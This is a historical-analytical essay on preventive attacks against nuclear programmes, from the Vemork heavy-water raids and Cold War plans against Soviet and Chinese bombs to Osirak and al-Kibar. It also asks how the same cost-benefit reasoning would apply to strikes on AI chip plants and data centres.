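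France was the first country to keep Norwegian heavy water from Germany. In March 1940, while Norway was still neutral, a French intelligence officer signed a contract for the whole stock of 185 kilograms and first claim on future output. Germany invaded Norway a month later and raised production from about 20 litres a year to a ton. According to Waltham (1998), in *An Early History of Heavy Water*, German physicists estimated that a reactor would need four or five tons, so their chemists designed improvements meant to supply that much every year.

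By spring 1942 British officials knew that a reactor using heavy water could make plutonium. They decided that heavy-water production at Vemork had to stop, according to the Norwegian Industrial Workers Museum's *The operations*.

The first attempt, on 19 November 1942, failed. Two bombers left Scotland, each towing a glider, with 34 British soldiers in the two gliders. Both gliders and one bomber crashed in bad weather. Forty-one soldiers and airmen died, some in the crashes and others when the Germans killed the survivors they captured.

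On 28 February 1943 nine Norwegian soldiers, trained in Britain, blew up the equipment for the last stage of heavy water production in the factory's cellar. Nobody died. The men wore uniform to give the Germans less reason to take revenge on local people. Germany lost about 500 kilograms of heavy water. Workers repaired the equipment within two months, but production took five months to recover.

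Leslie Groves disliked British control of sabotage in Norway and demanded heavy bombing. On 16 November 1943, 173 American bombers attacked Vemork and Rjukan, killing 21 Norwegians. They badly damaged the factory and its power station but hardly touched the heavy-water equipment in the cellar. The Allies had not consulted the Norwegian government in exile, which protested. Although the equipment survived, the Germans stopped making heavy water there, mostly because they feared that more raids would endanger the explosives they also made at the site. The sabotage had been much more accurate, but the bombing persuaded the Germans that the site was no longer worth defending.

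The Germans then tried to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. On 20 February 1944 three Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across Lake Tinn, killing 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers. Most of the barrels held very dilute heavy water, equivalent to perhaps 500 kilograms of the pure liquid.

Eighty people died in the four operations. Jomar Brun, a Norsk Hydro engineer who helped the Allies, later calculated that Germany received about 2.5 tons of heavy water from Vemork, roughly half what it might have received without the operations.

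### Why the planners chose heavy water

The Allies attacked the heavy-water plant at Vemork partly because they knew where it was and how it worked. British intelligence knew almost nothing about atomic research inside Germany, and by May 1942 its agents had confirmed only that the research continued. But Leif Tronstad, a chemist who had helped plan the plant, had escaped to Britain in 1941, and people at Vemork were still sending reports. Heavy water had few uses outside atomic research, so Germany's growing demand for it was evidence of that research.

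The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that planners believed Vemork was the German programme's main chokepoint. They were right that Germany had no other large source of heavy water. Germany depended on heavy water partly by choice, because it had given up on using graphite instead. That decision is usually blamed on a faulty measurement, though *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) attributes it to shortages and wartime priorities. In late 1941 two German chemists proposed a second heavy-water plant, in Germany, but the army preferred to expand Vemork because it was cheaper. After the ferry sank, disputes over prices and patents with the chemical company IG Farben helped to delay a German plant until after the war.

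Laboratories were harder to find than a hydroelectric plant and less worth attacking. Waltham estimates that the German project had no more than 70 scientists, about 40 of whom spent more than half their time on the reactor. The scientists worked in ordinary university and institute buildings in several cities, and their equipment, unlike a hydroelectric plant, was small enough to move. Bombing a laboratory also wouldn't destroy what its scientists had learned unless it killed them.

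According to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), about a third of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics moved from Berlin to Hechingen, a small town in southern Germany, in the summer of 1943. On the night of 15 February 1944 a bomb hit the neighbouring Institute for Chemistry, where Otto Hahn had discovered fission, and both institutes then prepared to move south.

The hit on Hahn's institute may have been deliberate. The journalist Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that American officials wanted the Berlin institutes bombed, partly in the hope of killing scientists. The hit by itself is very weak evidence that anyone targeted the institute, because nearly 900 British bombers attacked Berlin that night and their crews could not pick out a single building in the dark.

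### The Tokyo laboratory

Japan's leading nuclear physicist, Yoshio Nishina, ran the army's atomic project at the Riken research institute in Tokyo. The navy separately asked a group of scientists whether a bomb was feasible. They concluded that enriching the uranium would take a tenth of Japan's electricity and half its copper output, and that Japan could not build a bomb before the war ended. The navy dropped its project in March 1943, though it later paid for another in Kyoto.

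On the night of 13 April 1945 American bombers set fire to a large area of Tokyo, and the building that held Nishina's uranium enrichment equipment burned down. The raid was almost certainly not meant to stop Japanese atomic work, although Schneider (1995), in *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes*, lists it among attacks meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. More than 300 bombers were attacking the city's arsenal district, as part of a campaign that burned most of Japan's large cities. Groves later wrote that he had made little effort to learn about Japanese atomic work, because Japan had too little uranium and industry to make a bomb. Kyoto, where the navy had its atomic project, escaped heavy bombing.

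Nishina's two cyclotrons, machines that speed up charged particles for experiments, survived the war, although Schneider writes that the bombs destroyed his cyclotron. In November 1945, after Japan had surrendered, American occupation troops broke up both machines, along with three others in Osaka and Kyoto, and dumped them in the sea. American scientists protested that the cyclotrons were for basic research, and the War Department admitted that it had made a mistake. This was the campaign's clearest case of deliberate damage to foundational research.

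### The plans against Heisenberg

The idea of kidnapping Heisenberg came from other physicists. In October 1942 Victor Weisskopf, who had helped to organise Szilard's secrecy scheme in 1939, and Hans Bethe suggested seizing him during a visit to Switzerland. Robert Oppenheimer passed on their information, but nobody acted on it. In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, planned to kidnap Heisenberg but abandoned the plan.

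In December 1944 the US Office of Strategic Services sent Moe Berg, a former professional baseball player, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and, by his own account, had orders to shoot Heisenberg if anything in the lecture suggested that a German bomb was close. The lecture was about an unrelated part of physics, and Berg did not shoot. Samuel Goudsmit had already found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb.

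Ordinary bombing probably put Heisenberg in more danger than Berg did. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, a biographical essay, describes him making his way through burning streets in Berlin in March 1943 to find his children, who were visiting their grandfather. Later that year another raid destroyed his home in Leipzig.

Killing Heisenberg in 1944 would have achieved very little. The German project lacked materials and political support, and it had a second reactor team under Kurt Diebner, whose design was better than the one Heisenberg favoured. Killing him in 1939 or 1940 might have mattered more, since he did much of the early theory. But the Allies could not have known then how much depended on him, and other German physicists could have worked much of it out without him.

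### Oranienburg

In early 1945 Groves learned that the Auer company was processing uranium for the German project at Oranienburg, about 15 miles north of Berlin. American troops could not get there first because the town was in the zone the Soviet Union would occupy, so Groves asked for an air raid.

On 15 March, 612 American aircraft dropped nearly 5,000 explosive bombs in 45 minutes on Oranienburg, a town of about 26,000 people, according to RealClearHistory's *Germany's WWII Duds Gets Deadlier* (2012). Soldiers also left for the Eastern Front from the town's railway station, so the raid had an ordinary military explanation. To disguise its purpose further, American bombers hit the German army's headquarters at Zossen on the same day.

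Germany surrendered less than eight weeks later, so the raid could hardly have affected German work on a bomb. It was a preventive attack on the future Soviet programme, carried out against a shared enemy while the Soviet Union was still an ally. It didn't work very well, because Soviet teams found a large amount of uranium elsewhere in Germany, and the plant's scientific director, Nikolaus Riehl, later organised the production of uranium metal in the Soviet Union.

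### What the raids changed

Some writers credit the Norwegian operations with stopping a German bomb. Schneider argues that the sinking of the ferry ended Germany's hopes of getting one during the war. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* suggests that the months of delay from the 1943 sabotage "may very well have prevented a German victory".

The main problem with these claims is that the German government had decided not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale by the autumn of 1942, before the first Allied soldiers set off for Vemork. Schneider also believes the ferry carried all of Germany's heavy water, but Heisenberg's team still had about 1.5 tons for its last reactor, at Haigerloch, a year later.

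After the war, Diebner made the more modest claim that the loss of Norwegian heavy water was the main reason Germany never built a working reactor. This is plausible, since the Haigerloch reactor needed about half as much material again to work, or roughly 0.75 tons more heavy water, and Brun thought Germany had lost 2.5 tons to the operations. But the reactor also needed more uranium, which Heisenberg's and Diebner's teams were dividing between them, and Diebner had an obvious motive for blaming Norwegian saboteurs instead of his colleagues. Popp and de Klerk, in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, argue that the experiments never really aimed at a self-sustaining reaction.

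Even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been years from a bomb. A reactor produces roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it generates, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. Each 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford could make that much in about 24 days. A one-megawatt reactor would need more than 16 years, and Haigerloch had no cooling system, so it could not have run even at that power for long.

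The historian Ole Kristian Grimnes, in the volume by Njølstad and colleagues, concludes that the operations had only a modest effect on German atomic research and none on the decision about a bomb. Physics World's *A daring raid*, a review of a book on the sabotage, likewise calls the resulting delay one problem among many. This seems right, but British planners could not have known it in 1942, when they saw destroying one plant as a precaution that required few resources.

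The later operations are harder to defend. From spring 1943, the British were coming to believe that Germany didn't expect to have a bomb in time for the war. The bombing and the ferry sinking came after that and killed 35 Norwegians. Secrecy among the Allies made it harder to reconsider the attacks. Nobody told Tronstad, who advised on the operations, that the danger was plutonium, and the physicists who understood this didn't tell the planners how many years Germany would need to make enough for a bomb.

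Olav Njølstad, the volume's editor, suggests another benefit, that the raids ended British and American fears of a German bomb. That is hard to believe, since the Americans were not reassured until they had captured documents in late 1944.

### Does AI have a Vemork?

The closest modern equivalent to Vemork is the supply of advanced chips. The few factories that make the best chips depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. A rival would need years to replace either the factories or ASML. But American AI companies depend on the same factories, so an American attack on the factories would be self-defeating. Washington has instead used export controls to try to keep the chips and machines from China, which is much more like the French contract of 1940 than the raids that followed. China's own chip factories would be a more natural target in a war, but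 they also make chips for phones, cars and much else.

Stopping production also leaves the existing stock in use. A reactor doesn't consume its heavy water, so the Allies attacked the ferry even though the plant had closed. AI chips also keep working for years, and China's are spread over many sites. Fuhrmann points out that attacks are less likely to succeed when the target has several important facilities. If an attacker had an independent 90% chance of destroying each site, it would have a 53% chance of destroying all six of six sites and a 12% chance of destroying all twenty of twenty.

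Destroying one data centre would therefore do little to delay an AI project, unless the project needs a single exceptionally large site to train its best model. Such a site would be easy to find, because it would need as much electricity as a city. An attacker could damage its power supply but would find it harder to keep it out of action, because operators can repair lines and bring in generators. An attack on the wider grid would also cut off homes and hospitals. Unlike an order for heavy water, a large order for chips or electricity is weak evidence of what the buyer intends.

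The biggest difference is that the Allies were already at war with Germany in 1943, so bombing Vemork couldn't start one. An attack is worth making if *B* is greater than *c* + *wW*, where *B* is the value of the delay, *c* is the direct losses from the attack, *w* is the chance that it starts a war and *W* is the losses from that war. For the Allies, *w* was zero. The 80 deaths were also few by the standards of the time, since Waltham's rough figure of 50 million dead in the war averages about 23,000 a day.

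In peacetime *w* matters far more, especially between states with nuclear weapons. If a strike on a Chinese data centre had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed 100 million people, the expected death toll from that war would be a million, however few people were in the building.

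## Plans to strike the Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes, 1945–1969

Three times between 1945 and 1969, officials of a great power considered a peacetime attack on a rival that was building nuclear weapons or had recently built them, but no attack followed. American officials discussed preventive war on the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1954, and attacks on China's nuclear plants in 1963 and 1964. In 1969 Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on China.

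### The logic of preventive war

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some peaceful bargain that both would prefer. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that a state may still attack a rising rival because the rival can't credibly promise not to use its future strength.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. If they fight today, the stronger state has a 70% chance of winning it, and the war costs each side 10. The stronger state expects 60 from fighting and the weaker one 20, so both would prefer to split it 65 to 35. But suppose the weaker state will soon have a new weapon that cuts its rival's chance of winning to 40%. It could then expect 50 from a war and would not settle for less. It can promise now to go on accepting 35, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. The stronger state therefore has to choose between 60 from war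 now and at most 50 from a later bargain.

This explains why a state might be tempted to strike, but not whether a strike would work. A strike is worthwhile only if (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* is greater than *C*, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of the feared outcome without a strike and after one, *L* is the loss that outcome would cause, and *C* combines the direct losses and the risk of war, as in the calculation for the Vemork raids.

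A hypothetical government fears that an armed rival will one day start a war with losses of 1,000 units. It puts the chance at 0.8% a year, or roughly 20% over 25 years. A strike would bring direct losses of 20 units and an 8% chance of starting an equally bad war immediately, so *C* is 20 + 80, or 100.

| Result of the strike | Chance of the feared war over 25 years | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
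|---|---|---|---|
| Programme almost certainly stopped for good | 2% | 180 | +80 |
| Programme delayed five years | 16% | 40 | −60 |
| Programme delayed five years, and the rival more hostile afterwards (1% a year) | 20% | 0 | −100 |

A raid that would be worthwhile if it ended the programme can be a bad decision if it only delays it. Even the strike that ends the programme is not worthwhile if its chance of starting a war is above 16%. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) points out that a delay can be worth more if the danger is likely to pass, for example because a hostile government may soon fall.

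### American talk of preventive war, 1945–1954

Air force officers were the most frequent advocates of attacking the Soviet Union. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wrote in 1945 that the only certain protection against aggression was to overcome it before it could begin. In 1948 the Air War College concluded that attacking before the Soviet Union had atomic weapons seemed to be the only way to make the United States secure. Outside the American government, Winston Churchill favoured preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the American monopoly on the bomb to force Moscow to accept international control of atomic energy.

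According to RAND, Leslie Groves told The New York Times in September 1945 that the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused the Baruch Plan. The plan did not exist until June 1946, so he probably meant international control in general. His proposal was unusual in naming atomic research as the target, at a time when the Soviet programme had little else to attack. American planners would have struggled to find the laboratories, because they had few sources on Soviet targets beyond prewar maps and information the Germans had collected during the war.

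Most advocates wanted something much larger than a raid, an atomic offensive against Soviet cities and industry. The United States could not have carried one out in the 1940s. It had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in July 1947 and 50 a year later. In December 1946 only 30 of its bombers could carry them, and many targets were so far away that the crews could not have flown home. Three military studies asked what an offensive would achieve:

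| Date | Study | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| May 1949 | Committee under General Hubert Harmon | 6–8 million casualties and 30–40% of industrial capacity lost, but no surrender; the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe |
| January 1950 | Weapons Systems Evaluation Group | 70–85% of bombers would reach their targets and 50–70% would return |
| February 1955 | The same group | 60 million deaths, but no high assurance of destroying the Soviet atomic force |

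Calls for war grew louder after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, urged Americans to become aggressors for peace. General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air University, told a reporter that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", and the air force removed him. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary, sent President Truman a plan to attack China from the air and sea, and to bomb the Soviet Union with atomic weapons if it joined in. Truman told him the plan was "malarky".

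In April 1950, President Truman approved NSC-68, a policy paper that rejected preventive war. President Eisenhower took the idea more seriously. He worried that decades of readiness for nuclear war would either drive the country to war or turn it into a dictatorship. In September 1953, a month after the Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion fuel, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they might have to consider whether duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment".

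In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed Eisenhower on a proposal to consider deliberately provoking a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, called this contrary to every principle on which the nation was founded. In January 1955 Eisenhower approved NSC 5501, a policy that the United States and its allies must reject preventive war and acts meant to provoke war. Truman and Eisenhower both kept the option of a preemptive attack if a Soviet attack seemed imminent.

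Eisenhower's greatest practical concern was what would follow a victory. He thought occupying the defeated country would be far beyond American resources. RAND finds that none of the advocates had an answer to this, and that many knew how weak the bomber force was. They compared the deaths from a war now with those from a war later, but left out the loss of allies, the occupation and the chance that the later war would never happen.

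The Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear weapons and provoked several dangerous crises, but it never attacked the United States or Western Europe.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb, 1961–1964

According to one of his advisers, President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, pressing a reluctant bureaucracy for ways to stop the Chinese programme. In January 1963 Bundy told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. Bundy later described the discussions as mere talk, but the documents include requests for military plans.

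In their first answer, in April 1963, the Joint Chiefs listed options from propaganda and blockade to a South Korean invasion of North Korea and a nuclear strike on a Chinese target. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, remembered as one of the most aggressive American generals, wrote that it was unrealistic to use open military force to make China accept a test ban. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether military action led to escalation or a quick Chinese surrender. In December the Joint Chiefs produced a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

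Kennedy also looked for partners. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington to propose commando raids. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down. He wanted to avoid a repeat of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The CIA and Taiwan agreed to study the idea.

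### What Washington knew, and what Robert Johnson concluded

American intelligence came mainly from satellites and from U-2 spy planes that Taiwanese pilots flew over China. The photographs were good, but analysts assumed China would make its first bomb from plutonium, as other countries had. They mistook part of the Baotou plant, which made materials for uranium enrichment, for a plutonium reactor. They also thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from ready, but it produced its first bomb-grade uranium in January 1964.

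Baotou and Lanzhou, the targets named in Burr and Richelson's documents, were production plants. An institute near Beijing, with a research reactor and a cyclotron, looked more like a site for foundational research. The CIA knew about the institute but did not know that it had made ten tons of the uranium compound that Lanzhou needed. Sparing it as a laboratory would have left part of the production line intact.

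Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, wrote the most careful analysis of the problem. In his first study, in 1963, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes passages in which he argued that even intercontinental missiles would not change this. He thought China wanted the bomb mainly to deter attacks on its own territory and would remain cautious.

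In April 1964 Johnson finished a second, secret study of four ways to attack:

| Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| American bombing | Too many flights needed to destroy the targets completely |
| Taiwanese bombing | Taiwan lacked the means, and American help would be obvious |
| Agents already in China | There were none available |
| A team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs, dropped by air | Could cause great damage but not destroy a plant completely |

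Johnson saw advantages in destroying the plants, mainly that India and perhaps Japan would have less reason to build bombs. But he expected a strike to gain only four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and Washington might not have found all the targets.

Some officials disagreed. Bundy thought the State Department was playing down the political effects. In September 1964 Henry Rowen of the Defense Department called the long-term consequences of a nuclear China "horrendous" and proposed a conventional air attack on the two main plants. He expected it to set China back two to five years and perhaps discourage it from rebuilding. Rowen and Johnson roughly agreed on the length of the delay but disagreed about *L*, the harm a nuclear China would do, and about whether China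 would rebuild.

On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test a bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The President agreed the same day. They did not rule out attacking if fighting broke out for some other reason, or acting jointly with Moscow. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted.

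China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. The day before, CIA scientists had predicted a test within six to eight months. Fallout showed that the bomb used uranium, so the plant to strike would have been Lanzhou. Chinese workers had already assembled the device once in August, so bombing the plant in September could have slowed later bombs but probably would not have prevented the first.

Burr and Richelson think that the Soviet refusal effectively settled the question, though President Johnson was also determined to avoid war with China and was running for election as the peace candidate. We cannot tell from the decision what Kennedy would have done, because he died before Robert Johnson finished the study of military action and probably never saw the first one.

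Johnson predicted Chinese behaviour much better than Kennedy did. China did not use its bomb to threaten its neighbours into submission, and it kept a small nuclear force for decades, though it has recently expanded that force to hundreds of warheads. The fear that the bomb would spread was better founded. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. RAND cites reports that China helped Pakistan's nuclear programme, which may have helped those of Libya and North Korea. A five-year delay might not have prevented any of this.

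### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

By 1969 Moscow was the one asking for help against China. In March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river. According to Chen and Wilson's *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*, the clash brought the two countries to the brink of general war. Over the following months Soviet leaders offered talks while hinting that they might attack China's nuclear sites, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

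On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to such an attack. According to the declassified American record, he said an attack would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and discredit Mao Zedong so badly that his opponents might take over. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been asking other governments similar questions. CNA, an American defence research organisation, finds that Beijing had dismissed earlier threats but took the threats of that summer much more seriously.

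It is hard to establish who in Moscow wanted to attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote in his memoir that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, favoured a massive nuclear strike and that other officers resisted, but this is only one defector's account. Moscow had better information about the Chinese sites than Washington had in 1964, because Soviet engineers had helped to plan some of them before 1960, but that information may have been out of date.

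Soviet leaders had strong reasons to hold back. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and probably had a few dozen nuclear weapons. It also had an enormous army and shared a border thousands of kilometres long with the Soviet Union. The United States did not encourage an attack, and on 5 September 1969 Elliot Richardson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, said publicly that it would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war. Six days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, and border talks began in October.

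Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to strike. If it was bluffing, the bluff helped to get China to the negotiating table but seriously damaged Soviet interests in the long term. Fear of a Soviet attack pushed Mao's government towards the United States, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. China never launched the nuclear attack that Davydov's argument implied, but the Soviet Union now faced an informal partnership between its two main rivals.

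### How uncertainty changes the decision

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) use a mathematical model to argue that wars over a change in the balance of power depend on what each side can see. They distinguish changes caused by economic growth from changes caused by a decision to arm. If a rival can see that decision perfectly, the model predicts peace, because a state that expects to be caught and attacked won't start arming. If the state can hide its decision, it may try to finish the weapon before anyone notices. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

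The strike in the first row of the earlier table brings the attacker a benefit of 180 and losses of 100. If the target is not building a weapon, the benefit is zero but the losses are the same. Striking on suspicion is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the target is building a weapon is above 100/180, or about 56%. If a better air force cut the losses to 45, the threshold would fall to 25%. At that level of suspicion, three out of four targets would not be building a weapon. Reducing the attacker's losses can therefore make mistaken wars more likely.

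Washington did not doubt that the Soviet Union and China wanted the bomb, but it was unsure when and where they would build it. Yet neither Stalin nor Mao gave up his programme for fear of an attack. The model can explain this, because a threat deters only if carrying it out would be worthwhile, and both men could reasonably doubt that an attack would be. Mao decided to build a bomb in January 1955, during a crisis in which the United States was threatening him, and American nuclear weapons on Taiwan later strengthened his belief that he had been right.

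### Why they held back

Fear of general war is the only explanation that fits all three cases well. The Soviet Union had no bomb until August 1949, but in the late 1940s its army could have taken much of Western Europe. In 1964 President Johnson was trying to keep China out of the Vietnam War. In 1969 the Soviet Union and China each had nuclear weapons and a large army near their border. Officials still made plans, but the fear gave them a reason to want the other superpower's consent first. Washington asked Moscow in 1963 and 1964, and Moscow sounded out Washington in 1969, but neither agreed.

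Poor intelligence mattered in the American cases, but less than the size of the errors suggests. Officials in 1964 knew they might have missed some targets, and Johnson's study treated this as a reason not to strike. They did not know that they were expecting the wrong kind of bomb, so that mistake can't have made them more cautious.

Moral objections were strongest in the debate about the Soviet Union. Many opponents of preventive war must have had reasons other than doubt that the United States could win, because the size of the atomic stockpile was so secret that most of them didn't know how small it was. Some of the keenest advocates did know. The public was also against preventive war. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 75% disagreed with going to war while the United States still had more bombs, and fewer than 14% agreed. The objection was to starting a war, though, since both presidents accepted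 plans to kill millions of people in retaliation. In 1964 officials worried more about how an attack on China would look abroad than about whether it was wrong.

Doubt that a strike's effects would last was central to Robert Johnson's argument about China, and also appeared in Harmon's finding that bombing would not destroy the roots of communism. This doubt is less evident in 1969, when Davydov spoke of effects lasting decades. Officials usually had several good reasons for restraint, so three cases can't show which of them would have been enough alone.

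### The strikes that never happened

A fair sample of preventive attacks has to include abandoned plans such as these three. Fuhrmann lists others that governments seriously considered. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and the Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa in the 1970s. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant several times in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi approved a raid that her government called off at the last minute. The United States considered striking North Korea in 1994.

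Adding abandoned plans still doesn't make the sample complete. Governments keep some files secret, and it can be hard to tell a serious plan from a routine military study. Also, programmes that rivals never thought of attacking leave no plans to find.

Knowing how the Cold War ended creates another bias. RAND judges that the American decisions against preventive war were sound, partly because deterrence held. But deterrence could have failed, and Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. The peaceful outcome is some evidence that *p*₀ was lower than the advocates of war believed, but it doesn't show that *p*₀ was small. The better defence of restraint is that, judging by the information available then, the proposed attacks would probably have failed.

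### The same calculation for AI

RAND researchers have since applied similar reasoning to AI, and the commitment problem applies there too. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a promise not to exploit it would be hard to believe. In 1949 and 1964, the United States was the leading power watching a weaker rival catch up. It is ahead in AI too, but this time China may have the stronger motive to strike, because it could fear that an American superintelligence would extend that lead.

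A strike would also be much more dangerous for the attacker than it would have been in 1964. China could not hit American cities then, but now China and the United States each have nuclear missiles that can reach the other. In that respect, the Soviet Union of the mid-1950s is a better comparison than the China of 1964.

Debs and Monteiro's distinction between growth and arming is harder to apply to AI. China could have stopped its bomb programme in 1964 without giving up much of its economy. AI data centres also serve ordinary customers, so a government that threatened to attack unless its rival stopped would have to say which ones it meant. If the rival couldn't prove what its chips were doing, it would have little reason to hold back, since it might be attacked anyway.

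Even a strike that crippled the leading American AI company would probably only delay American AI development, because the company's domestic competitors would still have their own chips and researchers, and a new reason to hurry. Johnson likewise expected that a strike on China's bomb programme would only delay it.

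## Attacks on the Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian programmes, 1980–2026

The great powers held back from bombing one another's nuclear plants in peacetime, but several governments have attacked those of weaker states without nuclear weapons, mainly Iraq, Syria and Iran. It is hard to say how much these attacks delayed the development of nuclear weapons, partly because losing a reactor may make a government want them more.

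### Osirak, 1980 and 1981

In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell Iraq a 40-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak, for the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. In April 1979 saboteurs, probably Israeli, blew up parts of the reactor in a French warehouse. In June 1980 Yahya al-Meshad, an Egyptian physicist working for Iraq, was murdered in Paris.

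According to Fuhrmann, Israel approached Iran in 1977 about a joint strike, but Iran wasn't interested until Iraq invaded it in September 1980. On 30 September four Iranian jets bombed Tuwaitha on their way home from another raid. They damaged cooling pipes, laboratories and training buildings but did little harm to the reactor. Some accounts suggest that the pilots chose the laboratories to avoid spreading radioactive material, while others suggest that they didn't know what they were bombing. Almost nobody protested, and even Iraq did not raise the raid at the United Nations.

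On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli bombers destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which had not yet started up, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, argued that bombing the reactor once it was running would have covered Baghdad in radiation. The Security Council condemned the raid, and the United States briefly held back four fighter jets Israel had ordered. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had been inspecting the site, had found no breach of the rules.

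Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium because its highly enriched fuel contained very little uranium-238, the isotope that turns into plutonium. A rough rule of a gram a day per megawatt gives nearly 15 kilograms a year for a 40-megawatt reactor, enough for two bombs, but it assumes fuel made mostly of uranium-238. Iraq would have had to place extra uranium around the core, where French technicians and IAEA inspectors might have noticed it. Published estimates of what Iraq could have made this way ran from very little to about 10 kilograms a year.

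### What Iraq did after the raid

People who think the raid worked point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, later thanked the Israeli air force's commander for making the Americans' job easier.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged this view in a 2011 article, *Revisiting Osirak*, which drew on Iraqi documents and interviews with Iraqi scientists. She found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a clear order or an organised weapons programme. Soon after the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar then led a secret effort to enrich uranium. Enrichment was technically harder than using a purchased reactor, but Iraq could do it without French technicians or inspectors.

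Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, told CNN in 2003 that the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. He is not a very reliable witness, since former colleagues accused him of exaggerating his own role, but other evidence also shows that the programme grew much larger.

Hal Brands and David Palkki, writing in the same journal in 2011, used captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam already wanted a bomb in the late 1970s. He hoped it would let Arab armies fight a conventional war against Israel without facing Israeli nuclear weapons. This supports Begin's fear but doesn't prove that Saddam would have got a bomb from Osirak. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that destroying the reactor may even have made an Iraqi bomb more likely, because the raid pushed Iraq off a route that inspectors were watching and on to an unmonitored one.

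### Bombing and inspection in Iraq, 1991–1998

When the air war against Iraq began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty that had been part of the weapons programme. According to Fuhrmann, many bombs missed, and some plants escaped because the Americans didn't know they existed or where they were.

Iraq had also begun a crash effort in 1990 to make a single bomb out of its highly enriched reactor fuel, including the French fuel meant for Osirak, which had survived the Israeli raid that destroyed the reactor. The war interrupted this work, and IAEA inspectors then removed the fuel and dismantled most of what the bombers had missed.

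American missiles hit an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah in January 1993 to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days to weaken its weapons programmes, but Fuhrmann finds only one target relevant to nuclear work, a building that held machine tools. The United States invaded in 2003 partly because it believed that Saddam had revived his nuclear weapons programme. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

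### Al-Kibar, 2007

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria had nearly finished a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. The building closely resembled the reactor where North Korea made its plutonium. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir that the CIA was highly confident about the reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium. He thought the raid would be easy but that bombing a country without warning would cause "severe blowback".

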